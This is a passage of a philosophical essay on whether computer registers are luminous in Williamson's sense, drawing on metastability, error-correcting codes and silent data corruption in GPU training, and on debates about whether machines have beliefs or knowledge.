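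He also notes that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time, because an arbiter, a circuit that makes such decisions, might always settle just after the experiment ends. The principle does lead us to expect that decisions will occasionally take much longer than usual. He reports that a well-designed test circuit can make an arbiter hang for milliseconds when it normally decides within a microsecond.

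### Where computers are exempt

Digital computers make a discrete decision at every step, each in a fixed time. According to Lamport, the principle does not rule this out, because the inputs to these decisions are normally not continuous. When a computer tests a register, the voltage for each bit lies in one of two separate ranges, because the computer never examines a register while a bit is changing. The proof by Lamport and Palais does not apply here because step 2 fails, since no gradual path leads from the inputs that count as 0 to those that count as 1.

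The exemption depends on timing, because a wire that changes from 0 to 1 has to cross the gap. A gate on the TTL chip can take up to 22 nanoseconds to respond to its input. A common clock controls when the register may change and when other circuits may use its value, so the machine doesn't read the wire during the change. The designer makes the interval between ticks long enough for every wire to settle.

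This works only for changes that the clock controls. A keyboard or network card can signal at any moment, usually by setting an interrupt flag, a bit that the computer checks on every instruction. If the device is setting the flag just as the computer checks it, the computer may read a voltage between the ranges for 0 and 1. Lamport's example is a wire at 2.5 V in a machine that uses 0 V and 5 V. Some circuits may treat this voltage as a 0 and others as a 1, so parts of the machine act on different values of the same bit. A similar problem arises whenever a computer converts a continuous quantity, such as the brightness of a video image, into a number.

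The computer could wait as long as necessary for the decision before starting its next instruction. Lamport notes that this would take little time on average, but most computers have a clock that keeps running whether or not the decision has been made.

### How long a bit can hang

A flip-flop stores one bit, which it copies from its input when the clock ticks. Inside it, two inverters, gates that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, feed each other in a loop. The loop is stable when one output is high and the other is low. If the input changes just as the clock closes the loop, both outputs can temporarily balance near the middle voltage, like a ball on top of a hill. This state, in which the circuit has settled on neither 0 nor 1, is called metastability.

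Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, models how the loop escapes. Let V be the difference between the two inverters' voltages. While V is small, the inverters amplify it at a rate proportional to its size, so that

V(t) = V<sub>0</sub> e<sup>t/τ</sup>,

where V<sub>0</sub> is the difference at the start and τ is a time constant of the circuit. If the loop counts as settled once the difference reaches V<sub>1</sub>, it takes a time of τ ln(V<sub>1</sub>/V<sub>0</sub>). Making the initial difference a thousand times smaller adds only about 7τ to this, but a difference of exactly zero would never grow. The equation also illustrates the reply to the objection about stable states. At any fixed time V depends continuously on V<sub>0</sub>, even though the value on which the loop finally settles depends only on whether V<sub>0</sub> is positive or negative.

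Nobody knows V<sub>0</sub> in advance, so engineers work with probabilities. A flip-flop that is metastable now has a probability of e<sup>−t/τ</sup> of still being metastable after a time t. The mean time between failures is

MTBF = e<sup>t/τ</sup> / (T<sub>w</sub> · f<sub>c</sub> · f<sub>d</sub>),

with these symbols:

- t is the time the design allows the flip-flop to settle.
- τ is the time constant, which depends on the circuit.
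- T<sub>w</sub> is the width of the window around a clock tick in which a change of input can cause metastability.
- f<sub>c</sub> is the clock frequency.
- f<sub>d</sub> is the number of times per second that the input changes.

The denominator gives the number of times per second that the flip-flop becomes metastable. Take T<sub>w</sub> = 20 picoseconds, a clock of 1 gigahertz and 100 million input changes a second. The flip-flop then becomes metastable two million times a second, or once every 500 ticks. How often this causes a failure depends on the time allowed for settling. With τ also at 20 picoseconds, the formula gives:

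| Time to settle | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 0.25 ns | about 0.13 seconds |
| 0.5 ns | about 10 hours |
| 0.75 ns | about 300 years |
| 1 ns | about 80 million years |

Engineers usually gain settling time by putting two flip-flops in a row, an arrangement called a synchronizer, so that the second reads the first only after a full clock cycle. Low supply voltage and extreme temperatures can raise τ sharply, and in an example from Ginosar, a two-flip-flop synchronizer fails every minute or two. A third flip-flop extends the interval to about a month, and a fourth to more than 1,000 years. *Supply Voltage and Temperature Variations in Synchronization Circuits*, by Beer and Ginosar, reports measurements in which the interval between failures gets shorter as chip features shrink to 65 nanometres and below.

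A synchronizer makes the stored bit definite, but that bit does not reliably show what the input was at the tick. If the input rises very close to a tick, the first flip-flop may settle on either value, so the output rises after one cycle or after two. The condition "the input was already high at that tick" is therefore not luminous to the machine, even if the synchronizer never fails. By the time the value reaches the last flip-flop, it has settled and the machine can copy it like any other bit, so "the last flip-flop holds 1" can be luminous.

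How much the remaining failures matter depends on what makes a case close. With 1 nanosecond to settle, the chance of a failure at a given tick is about 4 in 10<sup>25</sup>, so judged by probability, a failure could not easily happen. But a tiny change in when the input arrives would be enough to cause one. Berker says that a pessimist who believes his lottery ticket will lose does not know it, because in a very similar case the balls bounce slightly differently and the ticket wins. By that standard, a metastable failure may be a close case however rare it is, and no amount of settling time would make a bit that depends on an outside signal perfectly safe. A register whose input changes only at permitted times does not have this problem.

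### Working with a bit that nobody can check

Friedrichs, Függer and Lenzen (2016), in *Metastability-Containing Circuits*, cite Leonard Marino's 1981 proof that no digital circuit can avoid, resolve or detect metastability with certainty. A perfect detector would have to output a definite "yes" for voltages in the gap and a definite "no" for all others, which is another discrete decision about a continuous input. Metastability is therefore a condition of the machine's own hardware that is not luminous to it.

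A metastable bit can also make a circuit's output uncertain when an unknown bit would not. Take a circuit that computes "x or not x". If x is either 0 or 1 but unknown, the output must still be 1. Friedrichs and colleagues point out that if x is metastable, the output may be 0, 1 or metastable, because different parts of the circuit may treat x as different values.

Friedrichs and colleagues show that circuits can still limit the spread of metastability. If one input of a NAND gate is a stable 0, the output is 1 whatever the other input does. By arranging gates so that stable inputs override metastable ones, a designer can guarantee some outputs without detecting metastability. *Metastability-Containing Turing Machines* (Bund, Leshem and Medina, 2026) gives the example of a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of two data inputs, chosen by a select bit. If both data inputs are 1, the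 output should be 1 whichever is chosen, but a standard multiplexer can fail to output 1 when the select bit is metastable. A version with two extra gates still outputs 1 in that case.

Gray code, which changes only one bit at each step, makes the method useful for measurements. Suppose a converter measures a voltage on the border between 127 and 128. In ordinary binary, all eight bits could be metastable and settle on any number from 0 to 255. In Gray code, only the top bit changes, so a suitable converter leaves at most that bit metastable, and the result can settle only on 127 or 128. This guarantees that the measurement is off by at most one step, but the machine cannot determine which of the two numbers it will get, or even detect that the voltage was borderline.

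Friedrichs and colleagues apply this to synchronizing clocks. Each clock measures its time offset from the others, and circuits process the measurements while letting at most one bit of each number stay metastable. The result sets the speed of an oscillator, which can vary continuously. The metastable bit causes only a small error in that speed, so the circuits never have to resolve it to 0 or 1.

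A circuit that contains metastability may have to be exponentially larger than an ordinary one. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition* (2026) notes that special storage elements can reduce this overhead to linear by turning internal metastability into a late change of output. Bund and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine, for every program, how many different results its uncertain input bits could produce.

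### Is a gap enough of a jump?

Berker argues that confidence-safety is too strict, using the example of a light built to turn red whenever a room is above a certain temperature. To count as reliable at every moment under confidence-safety, he argues, the light would have to change colour discontinuously at the exact instant the temperature crossed the threshold. No physical light could do that, yet we could build one that people would be right to rely on. Berker adds that physical systems rarely, if ever, change discontinuously at the scale of everyday objects.

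Lamport's assumption of continuity supports Berker on the physics. A wire that changes from 0 to 1 passes through every voltage in between, as the light passes through every shade between its two colours. But confidence-safety concerns the cases in which a subject relies on something, and by De Rizzo's point about steepness, a change need not be instantaneous if no such case falls in the middle of it. If other circuits read a wire only at permitted times, no reading falls in the middle of a change, so the change has the same effect on confidence-safety as a jump would.

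The light lacks this protection, because the room can be at any temperature, including one right at the threshold, and people can look at the light at any time. It is like a circuit with an unsynchronised input, and Berker is right that it cannot meet the strict standard at every moment. He may also be right that the standard is too strict for knowledge. The case for luminous registers does not depend on this, since a working register's readings are safe by both the strict standard and the weaker one.

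A more serious objection concerns the moments when the voltage is changing. While a wire rises from 0.4 V to 2.4 V, there is an instant at which it first reaches 2.0 V, and no circuit is in a position to know this at that instant. If luminosity has to hold at such instants, "the wire carries a valid 1" is not luminous. The narrower condition "the wire carries a valid 1 at a moment when the design permits a read" is not affected by this objection. Between those moments, the machine has no up-to-date self-ascription about the wire, so it can't be said to know its state continuously.

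The gap makes the task easier without making the circuit any better at it, and the same arrangement would work for feelings. Someone who felt either freezing or hot whenever she considered whether she felt cold could always know which, even if she were as bad as anyone else at judging the cases in between. People cannot arrange this for their feelings, but chip designers can do it for a circuit by controlling when it reads a wire.

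## How stored and computed bits go wrong without notice

Careful timing keeps a register clear of metastability, but a bit that has settled on 0 or 1 can still have the wrong value. In a soft error, a cosmic-ray particle or some other disturbance flips a bit without damaging the memory cell, which will correctly hold the next value the machine writes to it. A defective processor has a lasting flaw in its circuits and gets some calculations wrong, perhaps only on certain inputs. Either fault causes silent data corruption if the hardware does not report the error.

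The effect on self-knowledge depends on where the fault occurs. Suppose the counting machine's counter is at 57 when a particle flips its top bit. The counter now holds 185, the machine copies a 1 into its cell, and the self-ascription is true, because the counter is now at 128 or more. The machine's count of the ticks is wrong, but it still reads its register correctly. If the particle flips the cell's bit instead, the counter stays at 57 and the cell wrongly represents it as 128 or more. A defect in the copying circuit can cause the same error, and can repeat it whenever the same conditions return.

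### Correcting a flipped bit

Many memories store extra check bits that let a circuit work out which bit has flipped. A small example is the eight-bit extended Hamming code, which keeps four data bits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 and check bits in the other four. The machine sets each check bit so that a particular group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

- Check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
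- Check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.
- Check bit 8 covers all eight positions.

When the machine reads the word, it counts the 1s in each group again. If one bit has flipped, the numbers of the failed checks among 1, 2 and 4 add up to its position. A flip in position 5, for example, makes checks 1 and 4 fail. Check 8 fails whenever an odd number of bits have flipped. The decoder, the circuit that interprets the checks, follows these rules:

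| Checks 1, 2 and 4 | Check 8 | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| All pass | Passes | Accepts the word |
| Any result | Fails | Assumes one flip and reverses it at the position given by the sum, or at position 8 if the sum is 0 |
| At least one fails | Passes | Reports an error that it cannot correct |

The code corrects any one flipped bit and detects any two, but it miscorrects three. Suppose the data bits are the top half of the counter, which is 0111 whenever the counter is between 112 and 127. The code stores them as 00011110. Disturbances then flip check bits 1, 2 and 8, giving 11011111. All four data bits are still right, but checks 1, 2 and 8 fail, so the decoder assumes a single flip at position 3 and changes the counter's top bit from 0 to 1. The result, 11111111, passes every check. The machine now reads its counter as 240 or more, and its error log shows a successful correction.

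The decoder turns every three-flip error into a wrong word and reports it as corrected. The code has 16 valid words, all with an even number of 1s, and any two of them differ in at least four positions. Each valid word has eight neighbours one flip away, and these 128 neighbours are all the eight-bit words with an odd number of 1s. Three flips always produce one of these neighbours. It is three flips from the original but only one flip from another valid word, so the decoder changes it to that word. Of the 70 possible four-flip errors, 14 turn one valid word into another, and no check fails. Server memory often uses a longer code with eight check bits for 64 data bits, which detects some three-flip errors and miscorrects others.

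An error-correcting code also depends on the circuits that apply it. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault at the technology company ByteDance in a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most of the calculation in AI training. The GPU saved an intermediate number and later read it back with one bit flipped. The code should have caught a single flip but did not respond, and Lei and colleagues suspect that the protection itself had failed.

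### Errors that a code preserves

An error-correcting code protects a value only after the machine encodes it. If an adder computes 57 + 1 as 59, the memory encodes 59, stores it and returns it, and every check passes. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) say in *TrainSDC* that a temporary arithmetic error is harder to detect than a lasting storage fault, because it leaves no trace when the same calculation is run again.

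A code that corrects single flips would often fail on the results of calculations too. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated logic-gate faults that leave a signal permanently stuck at 0 or 1 in a data-centre GPU running 63 small programs. Fewer than 40% of the resulting bit-flip errors affected only one bit. Only about 1% of the silent errors produced infinity or an invalid number, which are the easiest results for monitoring software to detect.

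### What operators of large fleets have found

Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, ran a library of tests on hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines and found hundreds of processors that silently computed wrong results. *SiliFuzz* (2021), a Google paper on testing processors, distinguishes logic bugs, which affect every chip of a design, from electrical defects, which affect only one or a few chips and often only one core in a chip.

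AI training is especially vulnerable to silent errors because thousands of GPUs exchange results for weeks, so one wrong value can spread to all of them. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites figures for training on 16,000 GPUs from Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models. Hardware failed about every 2.78 hours, and Meta attributed roughly 1.4% of the failures to silent corruption by GPUs, or about one every eight days. Google estimated one event every one to two weeks when it trained its Gemini models. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. It attributes 37 interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to invalid numbers or silent corruption, and traces all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than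 ten million.

These figures mostly cover faults that somebody noticed because training went wrong. Lei and colleagues built a system to look for faults that go unnoticed. Training often computes the same intermediate values twice to save memory, so the system compares short fingerprints of the two results. It also checks some matrix multiplications by a second method and reruns suspicious ones to compare the results bit by bit. Over 35 million GPU-hours, the system found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, only three of which had caused a visible training failure. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days.

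Lei and colleagues could reproduce every incident on the GPU where it first occurred, which points to defects rather than soft errors, but the faults did not appear on every run. The researchers repeated one multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. It occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity instead of the correct answer, about −8.58 × 10<sup>20</sup>. These errors occurred only for inputs within certain ranges. The manufacturer's diagnostic tests, which take hours, identified only two of eight machines that had previously shown silent corruption.

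Zheng and colleagues studied 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. When they replayed the calculation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million replays. Of ten training runs started from the same saved state on one cluster, six showed sudden jumps in the model's error and the other four showed none. The chips' status registers, performance counters and temperatures looked the same as those of healthy GPUs, and the number of memory errors that the codes reported did not correlate with the faults. On two GPUs, recording the intermediate results in detail made the errors less frequent, apparently because it changed the timing of the calculation.

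Researchers disagree about where the faults come from. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source in their cases, but Lei and colleagues traced one of theirs to memory. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, blame factory tests, which they say miss at least ten times as many defective chips as the industry's targets allow. Zheng and colleagues blame wear, because only a quarter of their cases appeared in tests before deployment and 40% appeared after about a year of use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which examines machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks, describes hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after enough stress, which could explain both why factory tests miss defective chips and why some faults appear only after long use.

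A bit error during training can be hard to notice when it occurs, even if it has a large effect on the final model. Xia and colleagues flipped bits at different points in the training of two small language models. The errors that caused the largest immediate jumps tended to fade. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine how strongly each word influences the others, and these caused only modest jumps when they occurred.

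### Why the checker can also fail

Repeating a calculation can expose errors that a storage code would preserve. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) simulated faults and found that repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update greatly reduced the harm. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta compares the GPUs in a server with one another, uses a vote to identify any GPU whose results differ from those of all the others, and automatically takes that server out of use.

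The mathematician John von Neumann analysed voting of this kind in a paper published in 1956. Suppose that three units each give a wrong bit with probability η, and that a voter outputs the majority value but makes its own mistakes with probability ε. If all the errors are independent, the final bit is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

When a voter takes the majority output of three units, the final bit can be wrong because at least two units are wrong or because the voter fails. If each unit fails independently once in 1,000 times and the voter once in a million, the final bit is wrong about four times in a million, or 250 times less often than the output of a single unit. Even with perfect units, the error rate would still be the voter's one in a million. A second voter could check the first, but it could fail too. Von Neumann showed that redundancy can keep the error rate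 of a large network low if its components fail rarely enough, but not that it can bring the rate to zero.

The formula also assumes that the units fail independently. Three chips with the same logic bug can all give the same wrong answer, and voting won't detect the error.

### Missed readings and false readings

A machine that copies register R into a cell can misread the condition "R holds 1". In a missed reading, the cell holds 0 when R holds 1, and in a false reading, it holds 1 when R holds 0.

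A missed reading is a direct counterexample to luminosity. The condition obtains and the machine has carried out its whole procedure for checking it, yet the machine does not know that it obtains. One such case is enough, however improbable. A second read may give the right answer if a particle hit the cell, but the machine has no reason to read again, and a lasting defect can spoil the second read too. The possibility of a second read therefore does not show that the machine was still in a position to know.

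A false reading can make true readings in close cases unsafe, though it is not itself a counterexample to luminosity, because the condition does not obtain in that case. For example, a reader that always outputs 1 is right whenever R holds 1, but it would have output 1 even if R had held 0. Its true readings are therefore not knowledge, and "R holds 1" is not luminous to this machine.

Both kinds of mistake differ from Williamson's margin for error, which affects only cases near a boundary. A particle can hit the counting machine's cell at a count of 3 as easily as at 127. Defects affect some inputs more than others, but those inputs need not be near the boundary. A faulty comparison circuit could give the wrong answer from 40 to 43 and the right one at both 127 and 128. The machine would then lack knowledge at 40 to 43 but have it at the boundary, where Margin implies it could not.

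### Whether a small chance of error destroys knowledge

Missed readings refute the claim that a system can always know what state it is in, but most readings are correct. In an interpreted system, a single faulty run can destroy knowledge. If any chance of error did the same in a real machine, the machine would know none of its bits.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider the same threat to human knowledge of the future in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*. Someone drops a marble and believes that it will land on the floor, but quantum mechanics gives it a tiny chance of passing straight through. If every outcome with some chance of happening occurs in a close case, she does not know where the marble will land, and hardly anyone knows anything about the future. They infer that anyone who accepts safety and rejects this scepticism must allow that some outcomes with a chance of happening occur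 in no close case.

It is harder to reject the weaker principle that if something has a high chance of happening, it happens in some close case. For example, if a washing machine has a high chance of breaking down, it could easily break down. Suppose a huge number of people drop marbles at once. Each marble will almost certainly land on the floor, but with enough marbles there is a high chance that at least one will not. By the weaker principle, there is a close case in which somebody's belief that her marble will land is false, so not everyone knows that her own marble will land. It would be arbitrary to single out one person as the exception, because they are all in the same position. But if none of them knows, what each person knows about her own marble depends on how many strangers are dropping theirs.

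Computers read enough bits for rare errors to be likely, whereas no realistic crowd could drop enough marbles for the rare outcome to be likely. Suppose each reading on sound hardware has a one in a trillion chance of a soft error, and 10,000 machines each make a billion readings in the next second. About ten of the ten trillion readings will be wrong. Defective chips do not create the same puzzle. They are in a worse position than sound ones, so denying them knowledge is not arbitrary.

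Strictly, the principle applies to the future, while a reading is about the present or the very recent past. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think a similar principle often holds for the present and recent past. For example, someone who has just won a lottery but has not heard the result could easily have been wrong in believing she has won, because she had a high chance of losing before the draw.

One solution they consider lets knowledge tolerate errors in a small proportion of close cases. A machine could then know the value of each of its bits despite the risk of soft errors. But if it had ten trillion bits, a little over a terabyte, it might know each one without knowing all of them together. Even reasoning from two known premises could fail to give knowledge. This solution also counts some lucky true beliefs as knowledge. In their example, a woman correctly predicts that a match will light,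 but friction fails to light it and a rare burst of radiation lights it instead. Similarly, a bit in a machine could flip twice on its way to the cell and arrive with the right value.

Another solution is to measure closeness separately for each subject, so that errors in other machines do not count. This does not help a machine that stores a terabyte, because errors in its own bits still count. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio therefore suggest measuring closeness separately for each belief, asking only whether that belief could easily have been false. They regard this as a serious option, although it too probably means giving up the principle that someone who knows several things can come to know their conjunction by deducing it. Measuring closeness this way suits the question of luminosity, which concerns one condition at a time.

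The remaining solution is to deny that a high chance of error makes error a close possibility. In *Probability and Danger* (2009), Williamson argues that safety is not a matter of probability, and that in extreme cases people can know truths that are objectively improbable. On this view, a machine could know the contents of its whole terabyte by combining its knowledge of single bits, even if the chance that all of them were right was only about 1 in 20,000. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio object that this removes the connection between knowledge and danger that made safety attractive. In his *Reply to John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio*, Williamson notes that some of the central issues arise for all but the most extreme theories of knowledge.

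On all these solutions except the one that relies on the subject alone, a sound machine can know a single bit despite a small chance of error. They differ mainly on what it can know by combining many bits. By Berker's standard for lottery tickets, though, a particle that narrowly misses the cell may still keep the machine from knowing the bit.

Long storage adds another problem. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio describe a person whose memory has a small chance of failing in each short interval, but a high chance of failing at some point over a long period. If it never fails, it seems she should keep her knowledge from each interval to the next, even though the whole process was very risky. A stored bit that survives for years is in the same situation. They note that which possibilities count as close can change with time, so a danger that has passed need not threaten the belief now. Computation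 raises a similar puzzle. If each step of a million-step calculation has a one in a million chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 63%.

### A machine in working order

Like the claim about the perfect counter, a claim that real registers are luminous has to be limited to machines in working order. If "in working order" only means "reads correctly", the claim has little content, and one could make a similar claim about people who judge their feelings correctly. If it means "free of defects", the condition is too weak, because soft errors also happen in cells without defects. A better condition would require that every circuit involved in the reading operates within its specified limits and that no disturbance flips a bit during the reading.

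The restriction must also apply to close cases, or a possible fault could still make a correct reading unsafe. *Two Notions Of Safety* (Dutant, 2010) distinguishes what could have happened in the particular circumstances from what happens in normal cases. A particle that narrowly misses a cell could have hit it, so only the second notion lets a designer disregard that possibility.

A machine cannot read whether it is working correctly the way it reads a bit. The defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied had normal status registers, and a self-test runs on the hardware it is testing. To be 95% confident that it has no fault that appears once in 100 million replays, a machine would need about 300 million correct replays. At one replay a second, that would take more than nine years, and the replays would have to include the inputs that trigger the fault. Lei and colleagues report that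 one faulty GPU passed every offline test after a restart, but that the fault returned a month later. Comparing results with other machines works better, but it relies on those machines and whatever compares the results to work correctly.

A sound machine may know what its register holds without knowing that it is sound. Williamson (2014) argues that someone can know something even when it is very improbable, on her own evidence, that she knows it. This conflicts with the KK principle, which Goodman and Salow (2017) state in *Taking a chance on KK* as follows: anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. KK in effect makes knowing a luminous condition. If it held for machines, a sound machine could read one bit, recognise that it knew the bit's value, and conclude without any test that its reader had worked. Without KK, two GPUs could have the same bit in their registers,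 the same self-ascription and the same record of passed tests, and only the sound one would know what its register held.

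## Whether reading a register counts as knowing something

The case for luminous registers assumes that a self-ascription is knowledge if it is true and safe. Suppose a working machine meets this standard for the condition "register R holds 1". One could conclude that the register refutes Williamson's claim that almost nothing is luminous, that it is a harmless exception to the claim, or that the machine doesn't know anything.

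### A counterexample or a curiosity

Srinivasan sums up Williamson's position as the claim that no non-trivial conditions are luminous. If that covers every possible subject, an ordinary computer seems to refute it. The condition "R holds 1" obtains in some cases and not in others, so it is not trivial in the way that a condition that never obtains is. Such conditions are also common, since a gigabyte of memory contains eight billion bits and the machine could make the same kind of record about any of them.

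The obvious reply is that such conditions are what Williamson called "curiosities". His target was the cognitive home, which mattered to philosophers because of what they hoped it would include. Srinivasan lists feelings, rationality, evidence, obligations and sameness of meaning. If evidence were luminous, for example, a person could always tell what evidence she had. A machine's access to a bit does not imply anything like this.

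This reply relies on the bit being unimportant. It would be much weaker if some state that mattered to the machine were just the value of a stored bit.

A condition can also escape Williamson's argument without being luminous. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz claims in *Luminosity Everywhere* (2006) that the argument fails for every condition, including the condition that it is raining outside, which is not luminous. Whether or not he is right, anyone who says that "R holds 1" is luminous has to show that the machine can know it, not just that Williamson's argument has a false premise.

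### What a record needs to be a belief

De Rizzo calls a state bright if anyone in it is always in a position to believe that she is in it. If knowing something implies believing it, every luminous state is bright. A machine without beliefs could then have no luminous states, even with perfect hardware and no margin for error in its readings.

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy argued that even a thermostat can believe that a room is too cold, too hot or all right. He thought ascribing a belief to a machine was legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it does about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine. By this standard, the counting machine believes that its counter is below 128 whenever its cell holds 0. McCarthy added that the thermostat has no introspective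 beliefs, because it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot. The counting machine has none either, since its record is about a counter, not another belief.

In *True Believers* (1981), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that something is a believer if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour. Taking this stance means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The counting machine barely qualifies, because attributing a belief to it lets us predict only whether a lamp is lit, which we could predict equally well from the wiring diagram. But Dennett sees no sharp line between a thermostat and a believer. A program that used R in planning and correcting its work would have a better claim to believe that R holds 1. The lack of a sharp line does not give the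 counter a margin for error, because the record in the cell has the same status at 3 as at 127.

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), defines knowledge as belief that information causes or sustains. A signal carries the information that P if P has probability 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but a lower probability given that knowledge alone. If all 256 counter values are equally likely, the probability that the counter is below 128 is one half before the read, and a 0 in the cell raises it to 1 on perfect hardware. The cell therefore carries the information that the counter is below 128, but that alone does not make it a belief. The same 0 also carries the information that the top bit was 0 and that the voltage on a certain wire was low. Dretske denied that simple instruments have beliefs because they cannot separate one such piece of information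 from the others that come with it.

John Searle makes the more radical objection that syntax, the manipulation of symbols by their form, is not enough for meaning. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines a person who knows no Chinese and matches Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols by following an English rulebook. Her answers could pass for a native speaker's, but she understands none of them. One common answer to Searle is that symbols get their meaning from causal connections to what they stand for, and the cell already has such a connection to the counter. Searle replies that a sensor would only give her more symbols she does not understand, and he could say the same of a circuit that copies a bit.

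Searle also ridiculed the idea that a thermostat has beliefs, arguing that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure. This is a problem for luminous registers. The machine's self-ascription satisfies confidence-safety because the machine relies on it completely or not at all, but for Searle this lack of degrees is a reason to deny that it is a belief. The problem isn't decisive, since the Henrietta whose confidence jumps at the halfway mark still has beliefs about her glass.

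Beliefs normally respond to other evidence too. A review of *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Skepticism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes someone who feels pain but has impressive, misleading evidence that her pain is an illusion. It suggests that her judgement may then not be justified well enough to be knowledge. If a diagnostic program wrongly reported that the counting machine's copying circuit was broken, the machine would go on using the cell as before. Its record would stay safe, but a record that no evidence could affect is a poor candidate for a belief. A more sophisticated machine might stop relying on the record because of the false report. It would be more like a believer, but its condition might no longer be luminous.

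One could avoid every objection about belief by claiming only that the machine can reliably report that R holds 1 whenever it does. Halpern similarly uses "report" roughly where Williamson uses "know", and argues that Williamson's case against always knowing what one knows fails in the resulting framework. But a claim about what the machine can report does not contradict Williamson, whose thesis is about knowledge.

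### Whether a rock could do the same

Hilary Putnam and John Searle questioned whether a machine's computations are objective facts about it. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed number of states. Searle claimed in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990) that some pattern of molecular movements in the wall behind him had the same structure as the word processor WordStar.

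The trick is easy to apply to a register. Suppose a rock in the sun passes through four physical states in four seconds, and we label the first two "register 0, cell 0" and the last two "register 1, cell 1". Under this labelling, the rock's cell always matches its register. If this match were enough for knowledge, the rock would also have a luminous state.

David Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), replies that an implementation must also have the right structure in situations that do not arise. He concedes that this requirement alone excludes little, because any object with a clock and a dial can meet it for a simple automaton without inputs. He therefore adds that the separate parts of a computation must correspond to separate parts of the object, with the right causal connections between them. In the counting machine, a different bit in the register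 would have caused a different bit in the cell. No parts of the rock correspond to parts of the computation in this way, because each label describes the whole rock.

Safety also requires this kind of structure. Whether a record is safe depends on what the machine would have stored in close cases, and a labelling that fits only the actual history does not cover those cases. Chalmers's reply therefore gives us good reason to say that the counting machine copies a bit and the rock does not, but it does not show that the copy means anything to the machine.

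*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) uses principles of interpretation to work out what a machine's states mean. It starts from Williamson's proposal that we should interpret people so as to credit them with the most knowledge. If a speaker is looking at Bea, "she" refers to Bea, because the speaker then knows that Bea is in front of her. *Making AI Intelligible* suggests maximising the interpreter's knowledge instead. An engineer who reads a 0 in the cell as "the counter is below 128" learns something true every time, whereas reading it as "the counter is below 100" would mislead her whenever the counter is between 100 and 127. This gives the record a definite content, but one based on what the engineer can learn, which leaves open whether the machine believes anything.

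### Stalnaker's simple devices

Robert Stalnaker's account of knowledge is much more favourable to machines. In *Luminosity and the KK thesis* (2015), he uses a model of idealised information-carrying devices to defend the KK principle, on which anyone who knows something is in a position to know that they know it. In *Knowledge and Conditionals* (2019), he endorses the slogan that knowing whether something is so is the capacity to make one's actions depend on whether it is so. By that standard, the counting machine knows whether its counter is below 128, because the lamp depends on whether it is.

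In a model of this kind, a device's state carries the information that its surroundings are a certain way if, under normal conditions, they are that way whenever the device is in that state. Under normal conditions, the device knows whatever information its state carries. Suppose that a thermometer in normal conditions is never off by more than 2 degrees. When it reads 20, it knows that the temperature is between 18 and 22. It knows this even if the temperature is exactly 18, because it could not read 20 at 17.9 in normal conditions. An inexact instrument can therefore know that the temperature is at least 18 right up to that boundary.

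The model also makes the device's own states luminous. A thermometer's reading of 20 trivially carries the information that the thermometer reads 20. Because the link between the reading and the temperature holds in all normal cases, the reading also carries the information that the thermometer knows the temperature to be between 18 and 22, as KK requires.

If "normal" means "sound", a sound GPU therefore knows that it is sound, even without a test that a defective one would fail. A defective GPU does not know that it is sound, but it also does not know that it lacks this knowledge. In a review of *Knowledge and Conditionals*, Cariani notes that for Stalnaker, whether a knowledge claim is true can depend on what the speaker assumes about normal conditions. An engineer who assumes the hardware is sound might correctly say that the GPU knows the value of its bit, while a colleague checking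 for faults could not yet correctly say so.

Williamson objects in *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* that what is normal can change. When it had only just become normal for women to vote, it was not yet normal for this to be normal. The argument for KK depends on the premise that if something is normal, it is normal for it to be normal, and the example suggests that this premise can fail.

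Williamson also tests the model on someone who looks from a distance at a clock with one hand and no marks. How well she can tell two positions of the hand apart depends only on the angle between them. If any two positions one degree apart put her in exactly the same state, then so do all the positions round the dial, and she learns nothing by looking. Otherwise, every position puts her in a different state, and the model implies that she knows exactly which state she is in, however finely we divide the positions.

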